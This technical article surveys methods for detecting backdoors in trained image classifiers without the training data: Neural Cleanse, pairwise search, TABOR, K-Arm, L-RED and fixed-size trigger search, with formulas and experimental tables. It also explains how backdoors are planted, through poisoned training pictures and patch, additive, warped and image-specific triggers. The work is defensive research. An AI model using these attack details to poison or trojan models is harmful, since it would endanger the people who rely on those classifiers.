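# Detecting backdoors in trained image classifiers without the training data: statistics, assumptions and limits

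## What a backdoored classifier is and what the defender has to work with

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. A backdoored classifier does this accurately unless the picture contains a trigger, a pattern that an attacker chose in advance. When the trigger is present, the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen class, whatever else is in the picture. The learned rule that links the trigger to that class is the backdoor (some authors call it a "trojan"). The rule is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nothing marks which weights encode it.

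The attack goes back to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. They imagined a customer who lacks the computing power to train a network and pays an outside party to do it. Their most realistic case was a system for recognising US traffic signs, with 8,612 pictures in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Playing the dishonest trainer, they took pictures of stop signs, put a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, labelled these copies "speed limit" and trained the network on the mixture. The result classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. On ordinary pictures its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network they had trained honestly. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took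 the note down afterwards.)

Stop signs are the source class in this example and speed limits the target class. An attacker can pick one source class, several, or every class except the target; there are also "all-to-all" backdoors, which send each class to a different wrong one. The usual measure of how well a backdoor works is its attack success rate, the share of source-class pictures carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. With $D_S$ for a set of test pictures from the source classes, $B(x)$ for picture $x$ with the trigger in it, $f$ for the classifier and $t$ for the target class,

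$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in D_S : f(B(x)) = t\}|}{|D_S|}.$$

Papers differ in which pictures they count when calculating the attack success rate. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) includes pictures of the target class, which raises the rate slightly. With ten classes of equal size, a rate of 95% on the other nine becomes 95.5% overall if the target class's own pictures are still classified correctly with the trigger added. The difference hardly matters at the rates attackers aim for, which *DeBackdoor* puts above 95% for most attacks.

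Detection methods also often use two other quantities, the logit and the margin. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. If the logits for stop, speed limit and warning are 9, 4 and 1, the margin of "stop" is 5 and the margin of "speed limit" is −5.

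A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is a picture altered slightly so that a clean network misclassifies it. Such an alteration usually works on one picture and requires no tampering with the network, whereas a classic backdoor trigger works on many pictures because the network learned to respond to it. The distinction isn't sharp, since some small patterns also fool clean networks on many pictures, and these patterns cause problems for backdoor detectors.

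### How the trigger gets into the picture

Many detectors search for the trigger, and a search has to assume something about how the trigger changes a picture. The rule for making that change is the embedding function. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, write out the three common ones. An additive trigger is a small change $v$ to the pixel values,

$$\tilde{x} = [x + v]_c,$$

where the brackets cut any value that leaves the permitted range back to its edge. A patch trigger replaces part of the picture:

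$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot u.$$

Here $u$ is the patch, $m$ is a mask with the value 1 where the patch goes and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A blended trigger is a patch that lets the picture show through,

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - \alpha m) \odot x + \alpha m \odot u,$$

with a blending factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Close to 0 the pattern is hard to see. At 1 the formula becomes the patch formula again.

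The yellow square on the stop sign is a patch. Additive triggers can be far less conspicuous. *L-RED* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) used one that spreads over the whole picture and changes each pixel by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255, and another that changes only four pixels, by 50 steps each.

Some triggers fit none of the three formulas. A warped trigger moves the existing pixels instead of adding content. In *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021), the trigger is a particular small, smooth displacement of the pixels. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), a second network produces an image-specific trigger for each picture, and the trigger for one picture does not work on another. A defender who looks only for a patch may miss either kind.

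### Why ordinary testing does not help

Measuring the accuracy of a model from an untrusted source on labelled test images is almost useless for detecting a backdoor. The test images do not contain the trigger, so they do not activate the backdoor, and the attacker has every reason to keep the rest of the model's behaviour intact. In Gu and colleagues' account of the attack, the customer accepts the model only if its accuracy on a private test set reaches an agreed level, so the attacker must meet that level.

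A backdoor lowers accuracy on clean pictures only slightly, if at all. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the first trigger-searching detector, trained a classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic sign with a 4-by-4-pixel white square as the trigger. The attack success rate was 97.40%, and accuracy on clean pictures was 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for the same network without the backdoor. With 500 labelled pictures, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.8 percentage points, so a buyer could not detect a gap of a third of a point. The buyer also has no backdoor-free version of the model to compare it with. Sometimes the backdoored network is more accurate. One network in *BadNets*, with a flower as its trigger, scored 90.2% on clean pictures, slightly more than the network without a backdoor.

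The buyer also cannot find the trigger by trying every possibility. A colour patch of 4 by 4 pixels has 48 values with 256 settings each, which makes more than $10^{115}$ possible patches, not counting the different positions in the picture.

### Who has only the finished model

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) distinguishes three situations in which a defender can look for a backdoor. A defender who holds the training data can look for the doctored pictures, for instance by checking whether the pictures of one class form two distinct groups in the network's internal representation, and can then remove the suspicious group and retrain. A defender who runs the model can inspect each picture as it arrives, for instance by overlaying it with other pictures and raising an alarm if the predicted class stays the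 same. In the third situation, which this line of detectors addresses, the defender inspects the finished model after training but before use, without the training data.

Many people who rely on a classifier don't have its training data. A customer who outsourced the training has only what the trainer sent back. The user of a phone app never sees the data behind the app's classifier, and the owner of an old system may have lost the data years ago. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) adds a government agency that buys a model without rights to the training set, and a small firm that adapts someone else's pre-trained model to its own product.

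A backdoor may survive the small firm's own retraining in a weakened form. Gu and colleagues tested a similar case by retraining the final layers of a backdoored US sign network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean pictures and 61.6% on pictures with the trigger. For a network derived from an original without a backdoor, the accuracies were 72.7% and 70.2%.

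Even an honest trainer may deliver a backdoored model without knowing it. A dishonest trainer can alter the weights at will, but Xiang and colleagues stress that the basic attacker only needs to slip some pictures into the training set. Trainers who want large datasets gather pictures from many sources, which gives attackers an opportunity to do this.

When mistakes are dangerous, inspecting images as they arrive is a poor substitute for checking the model before deployment. Popovic and colleagues consider a developer who wants to build a purchased model into a self-driving car and must check it before a passenger encounters a doctored stop sign.

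### What the defender may hold, and what a detector can report

Defenders who lack the training data differ considerably in what else they have, so a detector that works for one may be unusable for another.

The biggest difference in defenders' access is whether they have the model's weights or only its outputs. With the weights, a defender can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise the score of a given class. Most searches for a trigger rely on these gradients. A model behind a web interface or inside a sealed program returns only answers. Popovic and colleagues work under that restriction, so they have to propose candidate triggers, try them and keep the promising ones. Of the 22 earlier techniques they compare, they find that only AEVA and B3D meet all their conditions, which are that the check happens before deployment, needs little data and uses only the outputs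 of a single model. Both techniques look for patches.

Most detectors also need a clean set, a small collection of untampered, labelled pictures that the defender gathers independently. Xiang and colleagues consider this a modest demand, because someone checking a dog-breed classifier trained on one public database could use another, and anyone who means to use a classifier probably has a few labelled pictures for testing it anyway. That seems right for dogs and traffic signs, but less obviously right where pictures are rare or expensive. Wang and colleagues, in *MM-BD*, give this as a reason for a detector that uses no pictures. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which examines models built on the image-and-text network CLIP, requires something in between, an auditor with the model's weights and about 1,000 unlabelled pictures from outside its subject area. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection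 via Head Random Probing* (2026) says most detectors are impractical for large numbers of models because they need clean samples, training data or gradient-based search.

Finally, some defenders have reference models, which are other networks they know to be clean or backdoored. With enough of these, a defender can train a second classifier to tell the two kinds apart, or at least find out what scores clean models normally get. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, supplied such models to the teams in its TrojAI programme. Xiang and colleagues call access to such models unrealistic, and Wang and colleagues argue in *MM-BD* that a defender who already had a clean model for the same task could just use that one. This objection is weaker for clean models for other tasks, or for models the defender trains for the purpose, though training many models takes a lot of images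 and computing.

At a minimum, a detector reports whether the model is backdoored. Many also identify the target class, some identify the source classes, and those that search for the trigger produce an estimate of it. A buyer who can get a model elsewhere needs only the verdict, since the sensible response to a backdoored model is to discard it. A defender who has to keep the model can add the estimated trigger to clean images, keep their correct labels, and train the model on them to weaken the backdoor.

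### Measuring a detector

Experimenters evaluate a detector by running it on models they know to be backdoored or clean. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. In *L-RED*, Xiang and colleagues trained 60 backdoored and 10 clean classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Using two clean images per class, their detector flagged 56 of the 60 backdoored models, a true positive rate of 93%, and 1 of the 10 clean ones, a false positive rate of 10%. They counted a detection as correct only if the detector also identified the right target class, which is a stricter test than flagging the model alone.

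The 10% false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from only ten clean models. One error in ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45%. Studies in this literature often test too few clean models, yet the false positive rate should matter most to a buyer if backdoors are rare. If ten models in a thousand have a backdoor, a detector with the rates above would flag about nine of them and 99 of the 990 clean models, so about one flag in twelve would be correct.

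Both rates depend on a threshold. A detector typically computes a score for the model and flags it if the score exceeds the threshold, so a lower threshold flags more backdoored models but also more clean ones. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if two backdoored models score 5 and 2 and two clean ones score 3 and 1, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairings (5 against 3, 5 against 1, 2 against 1), so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold would separate the two groups perfectly, but a defender with a single suspect model and no others to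 compare it with doesn't know where that threshold is.

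## Searching the image for the smallest working trigger

A defender who has a network's weights but has never seen the trigger can try to reconstruct it by searching for a small change that makes the network assign every picture to one class. Researchers call this trigger inversion.

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has a backdoor that makes it classify any sign with a white square of 4 by 4 pixels as "speed limit 80". Changing 16 pixels is then enough to move every test picture into that class. The class "no entry" has no backdoor, so a single pattern that moves every picture there has to override whatever the picture shows, which takes many more pixels. The defender can therefore search for the smallest pattern that moves every picture into each class, and check whether one class needs far fewer pixels than the others.

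Wang and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, write this premise as a pair of inequalities. Let $\delta_i$ be the size of the smallest change that moves the pictures of all other classes into class $i$, let $t$ be the target class and let $|T|$ be the size of the trigger. Then

$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i.$$

The left-hand inequality holds almost by definition. The trigger itself moves all pictures into class $t$, so the smallest change that does this can't be larger than the trigger. The right-hand inequality is an assumption. It holds if attackers keep their triggers small to avoid notice, and if no small pattern happens to move all pictures into a class that nobody attacked. The detectors below differ mainly in how they measure size and in which pictures they try to move.

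### One search per class

Neural Cleanse treats each class in turn as the suspected target. For class $t$ it looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $u$ to put into the patch formula, $\tilde{x} = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot u$. An attacker's patch either covers a pixel or leaves it alone, but a search that follows gradients has to be able to cover a pixel slightly more or slightly less. The mask can therefore take any value between 0 and 1. The search minimises

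$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} -\log p_t(\tilde{x}) \; + \; \lambda \, \|m\|_1 ,$$

where $X$ is the defender's set of clean pictures and $p_t(\tilde{x})$ is the probability that the network gives to class $t$ once the pattern is in the picture. The left-hand term is the cross-entropy loss. It is large when the network thinks class $t$ unlikely (4.6 at a probability of 1%) and almost zero when the network is sure of it (0.01 at 99%), so reducing it makes the pattern work better. The right-hand term keeps the pattern small. The L1 norm $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, which for an all-or-nothing mask is the number of pixels covered. The white square above has an L1 norm of 16.

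The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the search gives to keeping the mask small relative to making the pattern work. If $\lambda$ is too small, the search returns a pattern that works but covers half the picture, and if it is too large, the mask shrinks until the pattern stops working. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern always sends more than 99% of the clean pictures to class $t$, which in effect shrinks the mask as far as that level allows. They found that detection doesn't depend much on the exact level.

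A classifier with $K$ classes needs $K$ searches, which give $K$ mask sizes. An outlier test based on the anomaly index then checks whether the smallest is suspiciously small.

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues searched with the networks' own training pictures, which a buyer wouldn't have. They repeated the work with half of each test set and could still tell all the backdoored models from the clean ones. For PubFig, a dataset of photographs of 65 public figures, that was 325 pictures, or about five per person.

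#### What the search recovers

The experimenters knew the true triggers, so they could compare the recovered ones against them. In four of their backdoored models, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image. They got two more models, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, from the inventors of a different attack, in which the trigger is designed to activate particular neurons as strongly as possible. Sizes in the table are L1 norms of the mask.

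| Model | Classes | True trigger | Recovered trigger | Recovered as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

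Every recovered trigger is smaller than the true one, as the left-hand inequality requires, and works at least as well. The recovered triggers all have attack success rates above 97.5%, while the originals have rates above 97.0%. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the smaller size. The network may not have learned the exact shape and colour of the square, so a slightly different pattern can activate the backdoor more efficiently. The search also penalises every covered pixel, so it drops any that aren't needed to activate the backdoor. In PubFig, the images are 224 by 224 pixels and the true trigger is 24 by 24, but less than a third of the trigger's area was needed.

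In the four white-square models, the recovered pattern is in the right corner and looks roughly like the original. In the two Trojan models, it has a different position and appearance. Wang and colleagues think the Trojan attack disturbs many neurons besides those it targets, so that many patterns activate the backdoor and the search returns the smallest. Their comparison of neurons supports this. They listed the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the true trigger, then did the same for the recovered one. Neurons on both lists made up 58% to 89% of those on either list for the white-square models, but only 10% and 12% for the Trojan models.

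The mismatch helps detection, since a recovered trigger eleven times smaller than the real one makes the target class stand out more. But it matters to a defender who wants to repair the model. When Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons in Trojan Square that responded most to the recovered trigger, that trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the network on correctly labelled pictures that carried the recovered trigger cut the success rate of the attacker's trigger to 3.7%.

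The search also returns only one pattern per class, even if several triggers cause the model to predict that class. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign model with nine triggers for the same target class, each a white square in a different position. One round of searching and retraining found and disabled only one of them. Three rounds brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

#### The cost of many classes

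For the YouTube Face model, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, so searching all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on a single graphics card. Searching the Trojan models the same way could take up to 17 days.

Searching all 1,283 classes in full takes 5.2 hours, most of it spent refining patterns for classes that nobody attacked. Wang and colleagues noticed that the order of the classes by mask size settles after roughly ten steps of the search, long before the masks reach their final shape. They therefore ran all the searches only until the list of the 100 smallest masks was fairly stable, which took 35 minutes. They then spent another 44 minutes running the full search on those 100 classes and on 100 others picked at random to show how large a normal mask is. The whole procedure took 1.3 hours and still identified the true target class.

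### One search per pair of classes

Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern that moves the pictures of all other classes into the target class, which suits a backdoor that works on all of them. The method becomes less reliable when the backdoor works on only one source class. Suppose a trigger in a ten-class model turns automobiles into trucks and leaves the other classes alone. Automobiles are one ninth of the pictures that the search for "truck" has to move. The trigger moves those, but the pattern must also turn frogs, ships and horses into trucks, which requires a large change to the image. The final pattern for "truck" may then be about as large as the pattern for any other class.

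Xiang and colleagues avoid this in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers* by running a separate search for each ordered pair of classes. For source class $s$ and target class $t$, they look for the smallest additive change $v$ that moves at least a fraction $\pi$ of the clean pictures of class $s$, the set $D_s$, into class $t$:

$$\min_v \; \|v\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{|\{x \in D_s : f([x+v]_c) = t\}|}{|D_s|} \ge \pi .$$

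The L2 norm $\|v\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The search for an automobile-to-truck trigger uses only automobile images, so the trigger's effect on other classes, such as frogs, doesn't matter. Each ordered pair of classes needs its own search because a backdoor from automobile to truck doesn't show whether there is one from truck to automobile. With $K$ classes there are $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs, which makes 90 searches for 10 classes and 9,900 for 100.

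The idea comes from research on adversarial examples. In a clean network, a single change that makes every image of one class be classified as another must be much larger than a change tailored to one image. This does not hold for the pair of classes that a backdoor attacks.

Gradient descent can't minimise the formula directly, because the fraction of misclassified pictures changes in jumps. Xiang and colleagues start with no change, $v = 0$, and repeatedly take a small step that raises the average probability of class $t$ over the pictures in $D_s$. They stop as soon as the fraction reaches $\pi$, which they usually set to 0.8. The procedure doesn't penalise size, so the defender has no $\lambda$ to choose. The change tends to grow with every step, and the search stops early for an attacked pair. The change it finds needn't be the smallest possible, as long as it is far smaller for attacked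 pairs than for the rest. The choice of $\pi$ made little difference. When they varied it between 0.4 and 0.9 on one group of models, the detector found at least 80% of the backdoors at every value.

On a ten-class model, the pairwise method runs ninety searches and Neural Cleanse runs ten, but each pairwise search uses the pictures of one class instead of nine. With the same number of pictures per class, one step of all the searches together therefore takes the same amount of computation in both methods. In a test on ten-class models, the pairwise method took 698 seconds on average and Neural Cleanse took 912, because moving the pictures of one class to the target class takes fewer steps than moving those of nine. For both methods, computation rises with the square of the number of classes.

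#### How well the pairwise search works

Xiang and colleagues trained 100 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in four groups of 25. In the first group, changing four pixels by about 0.3 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, made the classifiers label automobiles as trucks. In the second, a chessboard pattern over the whole picture had the same effect, with pixel changes of about 0.005, too small to see. The third group used the same pattern, but with all nine classes other than the target as sources. The fourth had no backdoor. The detector had 100 clean pictures per class and used an order-statistic p-value to decide whether a classifier had a backdoor.

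| Group | Pairwise search | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 23 of 25 found | 9 of 25 found |
| Chessboard, one source class | 23 of 25 found | 4 of 25 found |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 25 of 25 found | 25 of 25 found |
| Clean | 0 of 25 flagged | 4 of 25 flagged |

The pairwise detector's result counted as correct only if it identified a correct source class as well as the target class, while Neural Cleanse had to identify only the target. The pairwise detector flagged both of the chessboard models it was scored as missing and identified the right target in each, but it did not identify a correct source class. With no false alarms in 25 clean models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 14%.

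The inventors of the competing detector ran this comparison, and it isn't quite fair to Neural Cleanse. They seem to have held $\lambda$ fixed during the search, whereas Wang and colleagues adjust it, and their triggers were additive changes instead of patches. But the two chessboard groups used the same kind of trigger and the same detector settings, and Neural Cleanse's detections rose from 4 of 25 to 25 of 25 when the number of source classes rose from one to nine. The number of source classes therefore explains most of its failures here, even if the tuning also contributed.

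Neural Cleanse found some of the single-source backdoors because backdoors tend to affect classes other than the source. If a network is trained to classify automobiles with a trigger as trucks, the trigger may also make it classify other vehicles, or even animals, as trucks. Xiang and colleagues call this "collateral damage" and saw it in many of their models. They suggest that it is greatest for classes resembling the source class. Whenever their detector named the wrong source class, the true trigger also caused more than 88% of that class's pictures to be classified as the target.

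The pairwise search recovers a smaller trigger than the attacker's, just as Neural Cleanse does. Xiang and colleagues trained another 25 models with a much stronger chessboard, whose L2 norm was 1.2. This is about the size of change that an unattacked pair needs (1.24 on average), so the premise that the trigger is unusually small no longer held. The recovered chessboards had an average norm of 0.10, and the detector found all 25 backdoors. A detector of this kind therefore needs the network to respond to a small version of the trigger, even if the attacker's own trigger is larger.

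Some pairs of classes are close even without an attack. If a classifier already labels one in ten cat pictures as dogs, the search for a change that turns cats into dogs starts partway to its goal and may return a suspiciously small change. To correct for this, Xiang and colleagues record the size of the change and the fraction of pictures classified as the target at each step of the search. They fit a curve through these points, extend it back to where the fraction would be zero, and add the extra distance to the size of the change. With the correction, the detector found 24 of the 25 four-pixel backdoors instead of 23. The uncorrected version had no false alarms, so the experiment can't show how well the correction prevents them. The correction also doesn't help with pairs that look alike to the network but that it rarely confuses, which Xiang and colleagues describe as an open problem.

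*Neural Cleanse* also proposes searching by pairs, for backdoors with few source classes. Wang and colleagues tried this successfully on one classifier of handwritten digits. They left a thorough test, and a way to reduce the number of searches, to later work.

### Three repairs to the search

#### TABOR: patterns that no attacker would use

A search for small triggers can return patterns that are not backdoors, because clean networks also respond to some small patterns. The more of these the search returns, the harder it is for an outlier test to pick out the attacker's trigger. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) report in *TABOR* that Neural Cleanse fails almost completely when the trigger's size, shape and position vary.

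Guo and colleagues' detector keeps Neural Cleanse's mask, pattern and loss, and adds penalties for patterns that don't look like triggers. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) says the penalties apply to patterns that are too large, consist of scattered pixels, or lie away from the edge of the image. Another penalty discourages patterns that cover the object's important features. The penalties steer the search towards compact patterns near the border. To compare classes, the detector uses a new measure of trigger quality instead of mask size. Guo and colleagues tested it on several datasets and network designs, and report that it detects backdoors and restores triggers better than Neural Cleanse.

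TABOR makes a stronger assumption about the attacker. Its penalties push the search away from triggers that cover the object being classified, but the Post-it note in *BadNets* sat on the stop sign, and glasses worn as a trigger cover part of the face. TABOR also looks for a trigger that moves all other classes to the target at once, so it has the same trouble with attacks that use a single source class. Xiang, Miller and colleagues left it out of their comparison for these reasons and tested the less restrictive Neural Cleanse instead.

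#### K-Arm: too many classes

With 9,900 pairs, nearly all the searching goes into pairs that nobody attacked. Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks Through K-Arm Optimization*, treat dividing the search among pairs as a "multi-armed bandit" problem from probability theory, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of pulls among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler risks missing a better machine by playing only the one that has paid best so far, but wastes money on bad machines by playing them all equally.

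In K-Arm, each machine is a candidate class and each pull is a short stretch of trigger search. After each pull, the detector picks the next class partly at random, favoring those whose patterns are already small and effective, so a class that started badly can still get another turn. The early stopping in Neural Cleanse saves time in a similar way, but it draws up its shortlist once and never returns to the classes it dropped.

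Like TABOR, K-Arm uses the mask-and-pattern form of Neural Cleanse, but it searches in a different order. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao and colleagues, 2022) notes that most detectors of this type use the same form. There is more evidence for K-Arm than for the other detectors in this section. Shen and colleagues ran it on more than 4,000 models from the first four rounds of the TrojAI competition, where it led the leaderboard when they submitted the paper. They report that it was faster and more accurate than five other techniques.

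#### L-RED: too few clean pictures

The pairwise search needs enough pictures of each class. With only a handful of automobiles, a small change may happen to make the classifier label most of them as ships, so the search finds small changes for unattacked pairs too. *L-RED* avoids this problem by pooling the pictures of all classes, as Neural Cleanse does, but it also identifies which classes the backdoor affects as part of the search.

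For each suspected target $t$, Xiang and colleagues give every other class $s$ a weight $w_s$, with the weights adding up to 1. Let $q_s(v)$ be the fraction of class $s$ that the change $v$ moves into class $t$. The search looks for the smallest $v$ whose weighted success

$$Q = \sum_{s \ne t} w_s \, q_s(v)$$

reaches $\pi$, here 0.9. All classes start with the same weight. After each small step of $v$, the weights change to

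$$w_s = \frac{e^{\,q_s(v)/T}}{\sum_{c \ne t} e^{\,q_c(v)/T}}, \qquad T = -\log Q .$$

$T$ controls how strongly the weights favour the classes that the change moves most easily. Early in the search on a model with ten classes and one source class, $v$ might move 30% of the source class and 7.5% of each of the other eight. Then $Q$ is 0.1 and $T$ is 2.3, and the source class gets a weight of 0.12, barely more than the equal share of 0.11. Later, when $Q$ has reached 0.8, $T$ is only 0.22. If $v$ now moves 95% of the source class and 20% of each of the others, the source class gets a weight of 0.78. The search then concentrates on the source class, and the classes that the backdoor does not affect no longer force the change to grow.

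The search shifts the weight gradually because giving it all to the leading class from the beginning could make the search settle on a class that happened to lead for a few steps and never test the others again.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on the 60 backdoored and 10 clean CIFAR-10 models from the previous section, with eight clean pictures per class. On the same models, they also ran the pairwise search and a version of L-RED that kept its weights equal throughout, which amounts to assuming that every class is a source class.

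| Detector | One source class | Three source classes | Nine source classes | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-RED | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Equal weights | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Pairwise search | 7 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 3 of 10 |

The version with equal weights differs from L-RED only in its weights, so its row is a cleaner test of the source-class assumption than the earlier comparison with Neural Cleanse. The assumption doesn't reduce detections when it is true, but it prevents most of them when the backdoor has one source class. The pairwise search doesn't make this assumption, but it needs more than eight pictures per class. In the earlier experiments, it found more than 80% of the four-pixel backdoors with ten pictures per class, and its detection rate levelled off above 25 pictures per class.

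L-RED made its 56 detections out of 60 with two pictures per class in 129 to 169 seconds per model, compared with roughly 480 to 640 seconds with eight pictures per class. On one backdoored model with 100 classes, it needed one picture per class and less than three hours, while the pairwise search takes several days. Xiang and colleagues also tried it on one backdoored and one clean model for each of four other datasets and got all eight right, but one model of each kind per dataset is a very small sample.

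### Visible objects: fixing the size and measuring the success

All these searches look for a small pattern, but a trigger can also be an ordinary object, such as a tennis ball next to a dog or a pair of sunglasses on a face. Such an object may cover more of the picture than the patterns a search finds for unattacked classes, in which case size can't be used to identify the target class. Neural Cleanse had this problem even with plain squares. On traffic-sign pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, it could no longer distinguish the target class from the others once the square was larger than 14 by 14.

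For visible objects, Xiang and colleagues fix the size of the pattern and measure the highest success rate it can achieve, rather than fixing the success rate and searching for the smallest pattern. They call this measure the maximum achievable misclassification fraction.

For each ordered pair of classes, the detector reserves a square in the same place in every clean picture, such as the top left corner. It then searches for the square contents that make the model assign as many pictures of class $s$ as possible to class $t$, and records the fraction reassigned. It repeats the search for squares from 8% to 22% of the picture's width. On pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, these are the five sizes from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7, so a ten-class model, which has 90 ordered pairs, needs 450 searches. The score of a pair is the average fraction over all the sizes, and the detector flags the model if the highest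 score exceeds a threshold. The mask is fixed in advance, so this detector needs no $\lambda$ either.

A small square in an arbitrary corner can reveal a tennis ball trigger only if the backdoor responds to a ball in that corner and to part of a ball. Xiang and colleagues argue that both are usually true of visible triggers. An attacker who wants the object to look natural has to put it in a different place in each picture, so the network learns to react to it anywhere. In one experiment, they always put the trigger, a butterfly, in the bottom left corner of the training pictures. It worked on 99.7% of test pictures when it was in exactly the same place, 47.8% when they moved it up by one pixel row, and 4.1% when they placed it at random. They conclude that an attacker has good reason to vary the position.

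The evidence on partial objects is more mixed. Cropping the objects to 64% of their original size left the success rate at 96% for a rainbow and 85% for a small bug, but only about 40% for sunglasses and for a group of bullet holes. However, the detector doesn't need a crop of the real object, because it can fill its square with whatever the network responds to most.

#### Tests on nine attacks

Xiang and colleagues trained nine backdoored models on five datasets, each with one source class, and a clean counterpart for each. A rainbow made one model classify aeroplanes as birds, a tennis ball made another classify chihuahuas as Abyssinian cats, and sunglasses made a third classify Barack Obama as Cristiano Ronaldo. The triggers worked on 84% to 99% of the source-class test pictures. Every backdoored model scored higher than every clean one, and any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 would have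 separated the two groups. In each backdoored model, the highest-scoring pair of classes was the attack's source and target.

Neural Cleanse detected two of the nine backdoors, although Xiang and colleagues had tuned $\lambda$ in its favour for each attack. They did not expect it to detect more, because every attack had a single source class. They attribute the two successes to collateral damage, meaning that the trigger also caused images from other classes to be misclassified as the target. Their own detector worked equally well on three further models whose triggers applied to every class except the target.

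Xiang and colleagues found the range of working thresholds by scoring both clean and backdoored models, and that range may shift with the number of clean pictures. A pattern that fools five pictures is easier to find than one that fools two hundred, so with few pictures even a clean model reaches a high score. In one of the small-photograph tests, the gap between the clean and backdoored models' scores was clear with more than 10 pictures per class and shrank below that. The Obama test had only nine pictures per person. The clean model's success rate quickly climbed to 100% as the square grew, though its average over all sizes stayed below the backdoored model's.

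The range of square sizes is also a compromise. The square must be large enough to hold enough of the trigger, but too small to fit a picture of the target class, which would make even a clean model assign images to that class. Xiang and colleagues used the same range for all nine attacks. For a new dataset, they suggest setting the upper limit at the size where about half of all pairs reach a modest success rate, such as 40%.

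They recommend running this detector alongside the pairwise search for faint additive triggers. The preprint claims that together they detect all evasive backdoors. The journal version, *Detecting scene-plausible perceptible backdoors in trained dnns* (2021), weakens this to "most evasive backdoors of interest". A defender who rejects any model that either detector flags will also reject more clean models than with one detector alone. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of clean models and the errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags almost 10%.

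## Searching inside the network for triggers that change the whole image

Neural Cleanse and its successors look for one small change in the pixels that works on every picture. No such change exists when the trigger is a warp, because a warp's effect on a pixel depends on its neighbours. It changes nothing in a uniform stretch of sky, but along the edge of a white wing it turns white pixels blue and blue pixels white. The image-specific triggers of *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* have even less in common from one picture to the next.

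Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, measured how badly Neural Cleanse, a pixel search, does on triggers that change the whole image. They ran it on backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers and added the recovered patterns to new pictures. When the real trigger was a patch, the recovered pattern sent 92% of the pictures to the target class. The figure was 62% for a warp and 56% for a trigger that reduces the number of colour levels. Neural Cleanse detected 19 of 20 models with a patch trigger, 8 of 20 with a warp, and 2 of 20 with an Instagram-style colour filter.

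Each layer of a network turns the values it receives into new values, called activations, and passes them on. A backdoored network assigns all pictures with the trigger to one class, so the trigger's changes to different pictures must have a similar effect somewhere before the output, even if they look unrelated in the pixels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that these changes can produce nearly the same pattern of activations in some internal layer.

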